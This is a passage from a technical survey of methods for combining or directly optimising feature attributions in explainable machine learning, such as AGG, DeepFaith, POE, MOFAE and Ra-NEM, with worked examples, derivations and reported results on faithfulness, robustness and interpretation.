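A larger network can take whole heatmaps as input and produce a new one. A U-Net, for instance, compresses an image and then rebuilds it, combining information from neighbouring pixels. Developers can train it to produce faithful, simple heatmaps, with a penalty for straying too far from a weighted average. Its output can lie outside the span of the input heatmaps and can even highlight regions that all the methods miss. If they highlight only the edge of an object, the network can learn to highlight the middle as well. But it learns this from its training images, and if the model being explained relies only on the edge in a particular image, filling in the middle makes the heatmap less faithful even though it looks better.

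*DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses base attributions only during training. It runs up to 14 methods on each training input, removes near-duplicates, and discards attributions that do poorly on any of ten faithfulness metrics. A transformer then learns to produce the remaining attributions from the input alone. Training gradually shifts from imitating these attributions to predicting how the model's output changes when parts of the input are missing. The resulting explainer isn't confined to the span of the base attributions, because it doesn't combine them when it explains a new input.

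DeepFaith had the best average rank across the ten metrics on all 12 tasks, though it tied for first on two. Some competitors were weak because Guo and colleagues gave LIME and KernelSHAP only ten samples per explanation. Their comparison of the two training goals is more informative. The table shows faithfulness correlation, where higher is better.

| Task | Imitation only | Model's responses only | Both |
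|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting age group from health data | 0.674 | 0.748 | 0.788 |
| Classifying retinal scans | 0.032 | 0.101 | 0.217 |

Guo and colleagues explain that the quality of existing methods limits what imitating them can achieve. The model's responses supplied information that the base attributions lacked. But training on the responses alone often failed to converge, so the base attributions were still a useful starting point.

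Once trained, DeepFaith produces each explanation in about 3 milliseconds or less, without access to the model. After a model update, its explanations will therefore still reflect the old version until DeepFaith is retrained.

### What the base attributions don't reveal

A rule that receives only the base attributions must return the same answer whenever they are the same, however complicated the rule is. Consider two models with two features:

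- Model A: f = x₁ + x₂
- Model B: f = x₁ + x₂ + (x₂ − x₁)³

We explain the input (1, 1) using (0, 0) as the baseline. The extra term in model B and its gradient are zero wherever the two features are equal, including on the straight line from the baseline to the input. Gradient methods that stay on this line therefore can't distinguish the models.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
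| Input×Gradient | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Integrated Gradients | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Fall in output without feature 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fall in output without feature 2 | 1 | 2 |

If the attribution should predict what happens when we remove one feature, the ideal attribution is (1, 1) for model A and (0, 2) for model B. These vectors are √2 apart, so any single attribution used for both models is at least √2/2, or about 0.71, away from one of them. This limit applies to the mean, the median, a vote and a neural network if the three attributions are their only input.

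This limit is different from the span limit. AGG queries the model when it chooses its weights, so it can measure how poorly (1, 1) fits model B. But all three base attributions are (1, 1), so every convex combination of them is also (1, 1). A network that combines heatmaps could output (0, 2), but it lacks the information to determine when it should.

| Rule | Can it leave the span? | What it uses to explain a prediction |
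|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum with fixed weights | No | Base attributions |
| AGG | No | Base attributions and the model's responses |
| Median or scaling by disagreement | Yes | Base attributions |
| Rank voting | Yes | Order of the features only |
| Rank voting with quality weights | Yes | Order of the features and the model's responses |
| Restricted Boltzmann Machine | Yes | Base attributions |
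| Network that combines heatmaps | Yes | Base attributions |
| DeepFaith | Yes | The input |

Training a separate combiner for each model helps because each combiner can learn corrections specific to its model. But if two inputs have the same base attributions, the combiner must still return the same result for both, even if the model treats them differently. Giving the combiner the input as well removes this restriction, although it still has to learn the difference from its training data.

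Two large networks will rarely match exactly on several heatmaps, but small differences are hard to use. Suppose we add SmoothGrad, with a noise standard deviation of 0.1, to the three methods. It returns (1, 1) for model A and (0.94, 1.06) for model B. Getting from there to (0, 2) requires multiplying a difference of 0.06 by about 17, which multiplies any sampling error in SmoothGrad by the same factor. Occlusion, which removes one feature at a time, separates the models much more reliably, returning (1, 1) for model A and (0, 2) for model B.

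## Computing an attribution directly from the desired properties

We can also compute the scores directly from the model, without combining existing attributions. Tadesse and colleagues do this with Property Optimized Explanations (POE), first posted in 2024 and published in 2025. POE treats every score as an unknown and looks for the scores that minimise a weighted mix of losses, one for each property the user wants. Yeh and colleagues had earlier done this for a single loss, deriving the scores that minimise infidelity.

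The right mix of properties depends on the task. In earlier studies that Tadesse and colleagues cite, people who audited a model did better with faithful explanations, even complex ones. Robust explanations helped more with "what if" questions, and smooth ones with detecting bias.

### The losses

POE explains a fixed set of N inputs together. Write wₙ for the attribution at input n and gₙ for the model's gradient there.

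| Property | Loss | What it penalises |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Σₙ ‖wₙ − gₙ‖² | Distance from the gradient |
| Robustness | Σₙ Σₘ Sₙₘ ‖wₙ − wₘ‖² | Different attributions for similar inputs |
| Smoothness | Σₙ Σⱼ Σₗ S̃ⱼₗ (wₙⱼ − wₙₗ)² | Different scores for similar features, such as neighbouring pixels |
| Complexity | Σₙ ‖wₙ‖₁ | The sum of the absolute scores |

Sₙₘ measures how similar two inputs are, and S̃ⱼₗ how similar two features are. The user sets a priority for each loss. The first three losses are quadratic in the scores, so minimising them is an unconstrained quadratic programme, which can be solved as a system of linear equations. The complexity loss adds absolute values, which a numerical solver can also handle.

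POE's alternative robustness loss uses the largest difference between attributions instead of the average. Its alternative faithfulness loss compares wₙᵀxₙ with the model's output f(xₙ), but this leaves the scores largely undetermined. For example, if the input is (1, 2) and the output is 4, the attributions (4, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 1) all have a loss of zero, so the choice between them depends on the other losses.

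Because all these losses are convex, POE can in theory reach every optimal trade-off by varying the priorities. A trade-off is optimal if no loss can be reduced without increasing another.

### The comparison with AGG

The main comparison used functions of three features: a sum of cubes, the same sum with interactions between features, a sum of sines, several mixtures of sines with other terms, and a sum of exponentials. Tadesse and colleagues explained each function on a grid with 100 values per feature, a million inputs in total. They gave AGG three versions of SmoothGrad and three of LIME, which differed in the amount of noise.

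On most functions, only POE covered the whole curve of optimal trade-offs between faithfulness and robustness. AGG's explanations for the sum of cubes were worse than POE's because its base attributions were poor. AGG's explanations also seem to have changed little when the priorities changed. On a cubic function, they always had the same top feature at settings of 0.5 and 0.9, while POE's top feature differed between those settings at 18% of the inputs.

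We can work out why SmoothGrad was a poor choice of base method here. With enough noisy copies of the input, its scores approach the averages in this table, where δ is the standard deviation of the noise.

| Function of each feature | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Effect of more noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| x³ | 3x² | 3x² + 3δ² | Less faithful, equally robust |
| eˣ | eˣ | exp(δ²/2) · eˣ | Less faithful and less robust |
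| sin x | cos x | exp(−δ²/2) · cos x | Less faithful, more robust |

For the cubic, SmoothGrad adds the same constant at every input, which doesn't make the attributions more alike. This explains why Tadesse and colleagues found that its robustness didn't depend on the noise. For the exponential, SmoothGrad makes every score larger, which increases the differences between inputs. More noise gives the intended trade-off only for the sine. On the cubic and the exponential, AGG therefore couldn't gain robustness from its three SmoothGrad attributions and had to rely on LIME.

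### Two base attributions that would match POE

The main experiments set every similarity Sₙₘ to 1, so we can solve for POE's attributions by hand. Let λ be the priority of robustness divided by that of faithfulness. Setting the derivative with respect to wₙ to zero gives

wₙ − gₙ + 2λN(wₙ − w̄) = 0

where w̄ is the mean of the N attributions. (The 2 is there because the robustness loss counts every pair of inputs twice.) If we add up this equation over all inputs, the second term cancels, so w̄ equals the mean gradient ḡ. Therefore

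wₙ = (gₙ + 2λN·ḡ) / (1 + 2λN)

The weights on gₙ and ḡ are non-negative, add up to one and are the same for every input, so POE's result is a convex combination of the gradient at the input and the mean gradient. The version of AGG in this comparison also uses one set of weights for all inputs, so it would match POE at every priority setting if it used these two base attributions. The gap between AGG and POE came from the choice of base attributions, not from the restriction to weighted sums.

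For example, the one-feature function x³ has gradients of 0, 3 and 12 at the inputs 0, 1 and 2, with a mean of 5. If λ is 1/6, both weights are 0.5.

| Attribution | Scores at 0, 1 and 2 | Faithfulness loss | Robustness loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0, 3, 12 | 0 | 468 |
| SmoothGrad, δ = 1 | 3, 6, 15 | 27 | 468 |
| Mean gradient | 5, 5, 5 | 78 | 0 |
| POE, λ = 1/6 | 2.5, 4, 8.5 | 19.5 | 117 |

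POE beats SmoothGrad on both losses. Every convex combination of the gradient and SmoothGrad has a robustness loss of 468, but AGG can match POE's result if the mean gradient replaces SmoothGrad.

The example also shows the whole trade-off curve. If the gradient has weight t, the faithfulness loss is (1 − t)² times the mean gradient's faithfulness loss, and the robustness loss is t² times the gradient's robustness loss. At t = 1/2, both losses are a quarter of those values. This is true for any function, as long as all inputs count as equally similar.

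The most robust end of the curve isn't useful, though, because every input there gets the same vector, which scores perfectly on any robustness measure. Treating all inputs as equally similar also penalises differences between inputs at opposite ends of the grid, whereas Decker and colleagues compare an input only with slightly perturbed copies of itself.

POE still averages gradients when only nearby inputs count as similar. Setting the derivatives to zero again gives a system of linear equations. If the similarities are symmetric and nonnegative, the solution at each input is a convex combination of the gradients at all N inputs, with weights that depend on the input. So without a smoothness or complexity term, POE's attributions stay in the span of those gradients, and a feature with zero gradient at every input gets a score of zero. However, AGG would then need all N gradients as base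 attributions and separate weights for each input, which is impractical when N is large.

The derivation also shows two drawbacks of the formula. First, an input's explanation depends on which other inputs are in the set. At x = 0 in the example, POE gives a score of 2.5, but if we remove the input x = 2 and keep λ at 1/6, the score drops to 0.6. Similarly, a loan applicant's explanation could change because someone else's application was added to the batch.

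The other is that the effect of the priorities depends on the number of inputs. With a million inputs and equal priorities, the weight on the gradient would be about one in two million. Using averages instead of sums in the losses would fix this, since the weight would then be 1/(1 + 2λ), or one third with equal priorities.

### Why smoothness and complexity are different

Smoothness breaks the equivalence because it mixes the scores of different features, which a weighted sum can't do. Take three pixels in a row with a gradient of (1, 0, 0), and count only neighbouring pixels as similar. If smoothness has half the priority of faithfulness, POE returns (0.625, 0.25, 0.125). If the second and third pixels also have zero gradients at every other input, any weighted sum of the gradients gives them a score of zero.

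The equivalence would still hold with a simpler smoothness term that treats all features as equally similar. Smoothing would then mix the gradient with a flat map that gives every feature the average score, and AGG could use flat maps as additional base attributions. But if similarity depends on the distance between pixels, each priority setting produces a different amount of blur, and a few fixed maps can only approximate the resulting range of maps.

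Tadesse and colleagues compared POE with SmoothGrad on ImageNet photographs to show that smoothness and robustness are separate properties. SmoothGrad can reduce the differences between attributions for similar inputs, but it didn't reduce those between neighbouring pixels.

Complexity breaks the equivalence because it sets some scores to exactly zero. With only faithfulness and complexity, POE's scores are

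wⱼ = sign(gⱼ) · max(|gⱼ| − κ/2, 0)

where κ is the priority of complexity divided by that of faithfulness. Every score moves towards zero by the same amount, and any score smaller than that becomes zero. With κ = 0.2, a gradient of (0.6, −0.3, 0.1) becomes (0.5, −0.2, 0), which isn't a multiple of the gradient. A weighted sum that includes the mean gradient could reach this vector only by coincidence.

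In this example, complexity measured by entropy also falls, from 0.90 to 0.60. But halving every score halves POE's complexity loss and leaves the entropy unchanged, so POE can lower this loss without making the explanation any simpler to read.

### Explaining new inputs

If the inputs arrive one at a time, POE needs a rule that gives an attribution for any input. Tadesse and colleagues use a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates an unknown function from a limited number of noisy observations. They treat the ideal attribution as the unknown function and the gradients at a set of chosen inputs as the observations. As the number of chosen inputs grows, the most probable function approaches the one that minimises the mix of faithfulness, robustness and smoothness losses. This version can't optimise for complexity.

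They tested it on the mathematical functions and on a ResNet-50 network, where they explained 1,000 ImageNet photographs using the gradients of up to 1,000 others. As they added more photographs, the total loss quickly approached the loss of the version given all its inputs in advance.

Using the Gaussian process requires deriving the similarities from its kernel, a function that sets how strongly the attributions at two inputs are related. These similarities can be negative. For three equally spaced inputs and a Gaussian kernel with a value of 0.5 between neighbours, the similarity is 0.89 between neighbours but −0.36 between the outer inputs. The robustness loss then rewards a difference between the outer attributions, which makes the priorities harder to interpret.

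### Searching for many trade-offs at once

With POE, the user must choose the priorities beforehand. The alternative is to generate many explanations with different trade-offs and let the user pick one. *Multi-objective Feature Attribution Explanation For Explainable Machine Learning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) does this with a framework called MOFAE, which optimises faithfulness, sensitivity and complexity together without merging them into one number. Its genetic algorithm repeatedly varies candidate explanations and keeps those with the best trade-offs.

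Wang and colleagues first showed that the three metrics conflict. They then compared MOFAE with six attribution methods on eight datasets and reported that it achieved higher faithfulness, lower sensitivity and lower complexity. It also produced a more diverse set of trade-offs among the metrics.

Tadesse and colleagues got less favourable results. They started MOFAE from AGG's six base attributions and 100 additional SmoothGrad attributions. On the sum of cubes and the exponential, MOFAE missed the most robust part of the curve, and on the cubic with interactions its explanations were worse than POE's. Because the search is random, the user can't ask for a particular balance.

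MOFAE could still be a better choice for someone who doesn't know which balance they want until they see the options. For some criteria, it could also find trade-offs that POE's approach would miss, because a weighted mix of losses is guaranteed to reach every optimal trade-off only if the losses are convex, and complexity measured by entropy is not convex.

Evolutionary search can also tune an existing method. *EVO-LRP* (2025) searches for LRP settings that improve faithfulness, sparseness and sensitivity. The result is still an LRP attribution, so this is closer to choosing the best base attribution than to computing the scores freely.

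### Training a network to produce the scores

POE and MOFAE both solve an optimisation problem to get their explanations. DeepFaith optimises once, when it trains its transformer, which learns first to imitate existing attributions and then to predict the model's responses.

The second training goal relies on a theorem that one attribution can be optimal under all ten faithfulness metrics that Guo and colleagues use. But the theorem assumes that a single attribution gives the best possible correlation between summed scores and changes in the output for every collection of feature sets, and such an attribution doesn't always exist. For example, none exists for a model whose output falls by 1 if either or both of two features are missing.

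| Features removed | Fall in output | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Only the first | 1 | φ₁ |
| Only the second | 1 | φ₂ |
| Both | 1 | φ₁ + φ₂ |

If we test with the first, second and fourth rows, the correlation is perfect only if φ₂ is zero. If we test with the first, third and fourth rows, it is perfect only if φ₁ is zero. No attribution gives a perfect correlation in both tests, because both scores would have to be zero, and there would then be no correlation.

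The experiments also show that other methods often beat DeepFaith on individual metrics, although it had the best average rank on every task. An attribution that was optimal on every metric would have an average rank of 1. DeepFaith's was 1.8 on the two tabular tasks, 2.1 to 2.9 on text, and 2.9 to 4.4 on images, where it was compared with 14 other methods.

We can also train an explainer without any base attributions. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) optimises the insertion and deletion curves directly with a method called Ra-NEM. A small network reads the image model's internal activations and ranks the pixels. During training, Ra-NEM keeps a random number of the top pixels, replaces the rest and measures the image model's confidence in its original prediction. The small network learns to choose pixels that preserve that confidence.

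Møller and colleagues measured faithfulness as the insertion score minus the deletion score on four networks. Ra-NEM had the highest average, 0.494, compared with 0.422 for RISE and 0.374 for Integrated Gradients. It came first on three networks but fifth on VGG16, where it was 0.139 behind RISE. Møller and colleagues suggest that Ra-NEM sometimes highlights the wrong area because it predicts a good ranking without testing it on the image being explained.

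Ra-NEM also did well on measures it wasn't trained on. It had the lowest average sensitivity of all the methods. On ResNet-50, removing its top-ranked 17% of pixels was enough on average to change the prediction, compared with 24% for RISE.

### What the computation costs

The time direct optimisation takes depends on the losses. For functions with few features, POE took less than 0.01 seconds per priority setting, compared with 33 seconds for AGG and 41 for MOFAE. This speed is expected for faithfulness and robustness with equal similarities, because the solution is just an average of two gradients.

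POE becomes much slower when it needs a solver, and Tadesse and colleagues name scalability as a limitation. For 1,000 colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, POE has about 150 million unknown scores, while AGG with seven methods has only 6,000 free weights.

Trained explainers are fast to use but take a lot of computation to set up. For one ImageNet task, Guo and colleagues ran 14 methods on 20,000 images and scored the results on ten metrics before training started. The nine methods with reported running times take a total of 0.57 seconds per image, or more than three hours for the whole set if run one after another.

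*Learn to Rank* (2026) calculates how many explanations it takes for similar upfront training to save time overall. Its explainer for a vision transformer took about 4.5 hours to train on four graphics cards. It saved time after about 1,200 explanations compared with a slow method that runs a new optimisation for every image, and after about 19,000 compared with the fastest of the three methods in the calculation. For a handful of loan decisions, AGG or a single method would therefore take less computation, while a trained explainer makes more sense for a large audit or for video.

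### When the loss is wrong

Optimising the scores directly also makes the result depend more on the choice of loss. For example, if a model outputs min(x, 1), its gradient at the input x = 2 is zero, so a score of zero minimises POE's faithfulness loss. But setting x to zero would reduce the output from 1 to 0, and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero would give a score of 1, which is unfaithful by POE's definition.

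Other definitions also disagree. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* proves that infidelity and two common tests of whether selected words explain a prediction can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. The choice of loss therefore partly determines which explanation is "best".

In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) optimised a single loss without restrictions by searching for the heatmap with the highest insertion score for each image. The table compares these heatmaps with those from Grad-CAM, RISE and a restricted version of the search, using ResNet-50 and 3,000 ImageNet photographs.

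| Heatmap | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Share of insertion score left after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.563 | 0.139 | 43% |
| RISE | 0.480 | 0.125 | 38% |
| Unrestricted search | 0.849 | 0.207 | 82% |
| Restricted search | 0.590 | 0.121 | 42% |

The unrestricted search had by far the highest insertion score, but its heatmaps consisted of scattered fragments. They also had the worst deletion score, although both metrics are meant to measure faithfulness.

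For the last column, Zhang and McMillan switched off the internal channels that had supported the original prediction. The unrestricted search kept most of its score, so the selected pixels must have triggered the prediction largely through other channels. In a separate test, the search started from a black image and still made ResNet-50 predict the requested class 97% of the time. The search had found patterns that drive the network's output, whether or not the network had used them in the original photograph.

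The restricted version blocks changes that would move the network's activations further from their values on the original image. It lost most of the gain in insertion score, but the success rate on black images fell to 0.1%.

Ra-NEM optimises similar curves without such a restriction, and its results on other metrics were good, possibly because it trains one network for all images and varies how it replaces missing pixels. This makes it harder to exploit the quirks of a single image. But Møller and colleagues didn't run the channel test, so we don't know how much of its score comes from the network's original reasoning.

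The small span of a weighted sum gives some protection against this problem, because AGG's few weights leave little room to build a pattern that exploits the metric. POE's quadratic losses are also less exposed than the insertion score, because minimizing them pulls the scores towards the gradient, whereas optimizing the insertion score searches for pixels that trigger a prediction.

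## What a combined attribution means

If Integrated Gradients gives income a score of 0.4, that is income's share of the difference between the applicant's approval score and the baseline's. The meaning of a 0.4 from a combined attribution isn't as obvious, because a weighted sum of several methods keeps some of the properties that give scores such a meaning and loses others.

### Which axioms survive

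Researchers often justify attribution methods by the axioms they satisfy. One axiom is completeness. Another requires a score of zero for any feature the model never uses. A third is linearity in the model, which requires the explanation of the sum of two models to equal the sum of their explanations. The table shows whether a combined attribution also satisfies these axioms when every base method satisfies them with the same baseline.

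| Axiom | Fixed weights that add up to one | Weights fitted to the model's responses | Absolute values divided by the largest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Survives | Survives | Fails |
| Zero for unused features | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Linearity in the model | Survives | Can fail | Fails |

If the methods use different baselines, the combined scores add up to the output minus a weighted average of the baselines' outputs. Our loan applicant has an approval score of 0.7. Suppose one method compares this with the average applicant's 0.3 and another with a typical approved applicant's 0.8. The totals are 0.4 and −0.1, and their plain mean is 0.15. This equals 0.7 minus 0.55, the average of the two baseline scores, which may not be any applicant's score.

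AGG's scaling to the range from 0 to 1 removes completeness, and multiplying by a constant can restore the total but not the signs. The loan attribution (0.6, −0.3, 0.1) becomes (1, 0.5, 0.17). Multiplying by 0.24 would restore the total of 0.4, but the result, (0.24, 0.12, 0.04), would count the applicant's debt in favour of approval.

Scaling also breaks linearity. If we double a model's output, linearity requires every score to double, but the scaled heatmap stays the same.

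Fitted weights can break linearity even without scaling. The next table shows attributions for three models at the input (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0). AGG uses the weights that best predict the effect of removing one feature at a time.

| Model | Input×Gradient | Integrated Gradients | Fall in output without each feature | Weight on Integrated Gradients | Combined attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
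| x₁x₂ | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 1) | 0 | (1, 1) |
| x₁² | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) |
| x₁x₂ + x₁² | (3, 1) | (1.5, 0.5) | (2, 1) | 0.6 | (2.1, 0.7) |

The first two combined attributions add up to (2, 1), but the third is (2.1, 0.7), because AGG used different weights for each model. With equal weights throughout, the three attributions would be (0.75, 0.75), (1.5, 0) and (2.25, 0.75), and the first two would add up to the third.

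Combining methods that satisfy all three axioms may gain little. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) proves that any such method stays close to the gradient multiplied by the difference between input and baseline, provided that the model is smooth and nearly linear and that a small change in the model causes only a small change in the attribution. For an exactly linear model, all these methods return the same vector, so the weights don't matter. The methods can differ substantially only where the model curves strongly, and there the axioms don't determine which is right.

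### Questions that complete methods can't settle

Satisfying the axioms doesn't guarantee a useful explanation either. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that complete and linear methods, which include Integrated Gradients and SHAP, can do no better than guessing on questions about how a model behaves near an input, such as whether raising an applicant's income would raise or lower the approval score.

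Suppose a model's approval score depends only on income. The score is 0.7 for an applicant who earns 50,000 and 0.3 at the baseline income of 30,000, so completeness fixes the attribution for income at 0.4. The attribution is the same whether the score is still rising at 50,000 or has been falling since 45,000, so the applicant can't tell from it whether a raise would help. Conversely, two models that behave identically around 50,000 get attributions of 0.4 and −0.2 if their baseline scores are 0.3 and 0.9.

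The theorem covers any rule that uses an attribution to classify the model as rising or falling. The rule's lowest probability of being right on a rising model and its lowest probability of being right on a falling one add up to at most 1, which a coin flip also achieves. The theorem assumes that the class of models includes simple piecewise linear functions, as neural networks do, and that the baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood in question. The linearity it requires applies only to models without interactions, where each feature's score must depend only on that feature's own function.

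Integrated Gradients satisfies both completeness and linearity, so *The Attribution Impossibility* is wrong to describe the result as a proof that the two properties can't coexist.

Attributions that fail in the worst case could still be useful for typical models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, then tested whether attributions could show which direction to change a feature in and whether the output is sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to random guessing.

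A fixed weighted sum of complete and linear methods has the same limitation, because it is also complete and linear if the weights add up to one and the methods share a baseline. Adding a method from outside this group may not help. The plain gradient shows whether the output rises or falls for a small enough change, but averaging it with Integrated Gradients can hide this. Suppose two models have gradients of 0.2 and −0.2 per 10,000 of income, and Integrated Gradients gives them 0.2 and 0.6. Both averages are 0.2, so the combined attribution can't distinguish the models, although the gradient alone can.

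AGG doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, because its scaled scores and several of its usual base methods aren't complete, but it still has the same problem. If a model uses only income, AGG gives income a score of 1 and every other feature 0, whether the output is rising or falling. Keeping the signs and totals wouldn't help if all the base methods were complete and linear with the same baseline. In our example, each would give income 0.4, so AGG would too, whatever its weights.

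Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly. To find out whether a raise helps, we can run the model with a slightly higher income. More complicated questions need more queries. They calculate that about 20,000 model evaluations would detect a dependence on ten pixels under a watermark at least 90% of the time, with no false alarms, as long as the model's output can't change too abruptly. AGG_faith already queries the model to fit its weights, but the user sees only the resulting heatmap.

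### Averaging answers to different questions

Another objection applies to any average across methods. Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements between methods to choices such as the baseline. These choices determine which question about the model a method answers. Methods that differ in them can disagree without either being wrong, and their average may not answer a question that anyone has.

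For example, income might score 0.6 when we compare the applicant with the average applicant and −0.2 when we compare them with a typical approved one. The first score explains why the applicant did better than most, and the second explains what still separates them from approval. The mean, 0.2, would mislead someone who wants to know why the applicant wasn't approved, because it suggests that the applicant's income is high enough.

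The same problem arises with correlated features. In the toy model f = 3x₁x₂ + x₃ + 2x₄, x₄ tends to be high when x₃ is high. The contribution of x₄ is 2x₄ if we ask how the model uses it, and 2x₄ plus the expected value of x₃ given x₄ if we ask what we can infer about the output from knowing x₄. Averaging the two contributions credits x₄ with half of that expected value, which is not the right answer to either question.

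Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, also argue against aggregating methods that disagree. They fine-tuned three networks on chest X-rays and measured how much each network's heatmaps from before fine-tuning overlapped with those from after, using 2,430 images that all the networks classified correctly both times. An overlap of 1 means the highlighted area stayed the same.

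| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 looks the most stable with LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 with Grad-CAM++. Averaging the two columns would put InceptionV3 first and hide that its lead depends on the method. The experiment covers only two closely related methods, though, so it doesn't show that combining heatmaps is always a mistake.

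An average of attributions can have a meaning, so the objection is also too strong if it denies this. Averaging Integrated Gradients over several baselines gives the expected attribution for a baseline drawn at random from them, which is a reasonable comparison if no single baseline stands out. In the toy model, x₁ contributes 0 if we consider it alone and 3x₁x₂ if we remove it from the full input. The mean, 1.5x₁x₂, is its Shapley value. This match holds only for interactions between two features. With three, the Shapley value gives each feature a third of the interaction, while the mean still gives each a half, so the mean's shares add up to 1.5 times the interaction.

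### Splitting the input space where methods disagree

Herbinger and colleagues' method, GRANITE, handles conflicting explanations by dividing the inputs into regions where the explanations agree, rather than by averaging them. It grows a decision tree. At each step, it tries splits on every feature, recomputes both explanations using only the data in each resulting region, and keeps the split that leaves the least disagreement.

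In the toy model, x₁ has opposite effects depending on whether x₂ is 1 or −1, so GRANITE splits on x₂. Where x₂ is 1, the contribution of x₁ is 3x₁ whether we consider it alone or remove it last. At x₁ = 0.5, both methods now give 1.5. Before the split they gave 0 and 1.5, with a mean of 0.75. A split on x₃ similarly removes the disagreement about x₄. The explanation now has two parts, a rule that identifies the region and the scores within it. The scores no longer include the effect of x₂, because x₂ doesn't vary inside the region.

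Herbinger and colleagues tested GRANITE on models that predict hourly bicycle rentals. One important split separated working days, when rentals peak at rush hour, from other days, when they peak in the afternoon. The table shows how much of the original disagreement remained on test data for three types of model.

| Source of disagreement | After one level of splits | After three levels |
|---|---|---|
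| How methods treat interactions | 26–42% | 3–6% |
| How methods treat correlated features | 21–37% | 2–16% |

Three levels produce at most eight regions, few enough for a person to read. But GRANITE may need many more if effects change smoothly. It also compares explanations that differ in how they treat interactions or correlations, so it doesn't offer a way to reconcile methods such as GradCAM and saliency on photographs.

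Agreement by itself isn't evidence of quality. A region with only one input would produce perfect agreement, because nothing varies within it and every contribution is zero. Herbinger and colleagues guard against this by requiring at least 20 data points per region and penalising extra regions.

### Judging the combination by its predictions

Defenders of AGG can reply that the base attributions don't have to measure the same thing. AGG_faith combines them to predict how the model responds to perturbations, and we can judge the combination by how well it predicts. A regression can likewise predict house prices from quantities as different as floor area and distance to a school.

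This reply gives AGG_faith's scores a definite meaning, because after rescaling by β they predict how far the output falls when we blur random parts of the image as well as any convex combination can. The reply is less helpful for the plain mean, whose weights don't depend on the model's responses, although we can still test the mean's predictions afterwards. It doesn't justify AGG_robust, which is based only on how much the attributions change.

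AGG_robust would give a constant attribution all the weight if every other method varies. AGG_opt also includes faithfulness, but it may still favor the constant attribution. Suppose a constant method has an infidelity of 1.2, and an informative one has an infidelity of 1.0 and a sensitivity of 0.5. If the average product of their prediction errors is 1.0, AGG_faith gives the constant method no weight, but AGG_opt, with the scaling that Decker and colleagues use, gives the constant method 91%.

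Guided Backpropagation may be a real example. Elangovan and Ting cite earlier work in which it behaved like an edge detector, highlighting outlines in the image regardless of the network's parameters. Such a method could be stable because a little noise hardly moves the edges. Guided Backpropagation was often the most stable single method in Decker and colleagues' robustness experiment, so AGG_robust's weights would tend to favour it.

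The faithfulness results don't settle whether this harmed the explanations, partly because the edges of an object are often useful for recognising it. Decker and colleagues didn't test whether the combined heatmap changes when the network's parameters are randomised. Anyone using AGG_robust should run this check on each base method first and leave out those that fail.

A different problem with judging by faithfulness is that researchers define it in several ways. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* compares infidelity with two criteria for explanations that select a few features. Sufficiency measures how far the output falls if we keep only the selected features, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness measures how far it falls if we remove them, so higher is better.

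These criteria can favour different explanations even in a simple case. Suppose a model gives a loan applicant a denial score of 1, based on a past bankruptcy, high debt and late payments, and we want to name one main reason.

| Reason | Denial score with only this feature | Sufficiency | Denial score without this feature | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
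| Debt | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Bankruptcy is the better reason by sufficiency, because it supports the denial more strongly on its own. Debt is the better reason by comprehensiveness, because the other features make up for the loss of bankruptcy more easily than for the loss of debt. The rankings differ even though both measurements are correct.

The paper argues that calling an explanation "faithful" doesn't settle what it claims about the model, which changes to the input are relevant to that claim, or how to combine the results. The setting can sometimes narrow these choices. In the United States, for example, lenders must give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. The paper examines a bank's proposal to select these reasons using a version of Shapley values, and finds that the legal setting supports some of the bank's choices but leaves others unresolved.

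For AGG, the perturbations and error measure determine what the scores mean. Weights fitted to blurred patches support a claim about blurred patches, but they don't show which single change would have led to an approval. If the user wants to know that, the perturbations should represent such changes.

### Averaging over models

An average over methods still describes only one trained model, and retraining could produce a model that relies on different features. *The Attribution Impossibility* proves that a ranking of correlated features can't be faithful, stable and complete at once. "Complete" here means that the ranking has no ties, not that the scores add up to the change in output.

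If two features are interchangeable, retraining can reverse which one the model relies on more. A ranking that is faithful to each model therefore changes between runs, while one that always keeps the same order is wrong for some of the models. The only stable ranking that doesn't contradict any of them is one that ties the two features.

The paper found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. It recommends averaging SHAP scores over at least 25 retrained models. With averaging, fewer than 1% of rankings flipped, but interchangeable features tie. More models are needed when two features are close in importance. By the paper's formula, 11 models are enough if the gap in importance is half the variation between runs, but 271 are needed if the gap is a tenth of it.

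Combining methods on one model isn't a substitute for examining retrained models, because a faithful explanation has to change if a retrained model relies on a different feature.

With several models, we can average their explanations, or we can average their predictions and explain the averaged model. For methods that are linear in the model, such as Integrated Gradients with a fixed baseline, both approaches give the same attribution. For other methods, the results can differ. If two models have gradients of 1 and −1 for a feature, saliency (the absolute value of the gradient) is 1 for each, so the average explanation is 1. But the averaged model has a gradient of 0, so its saliency is 0.

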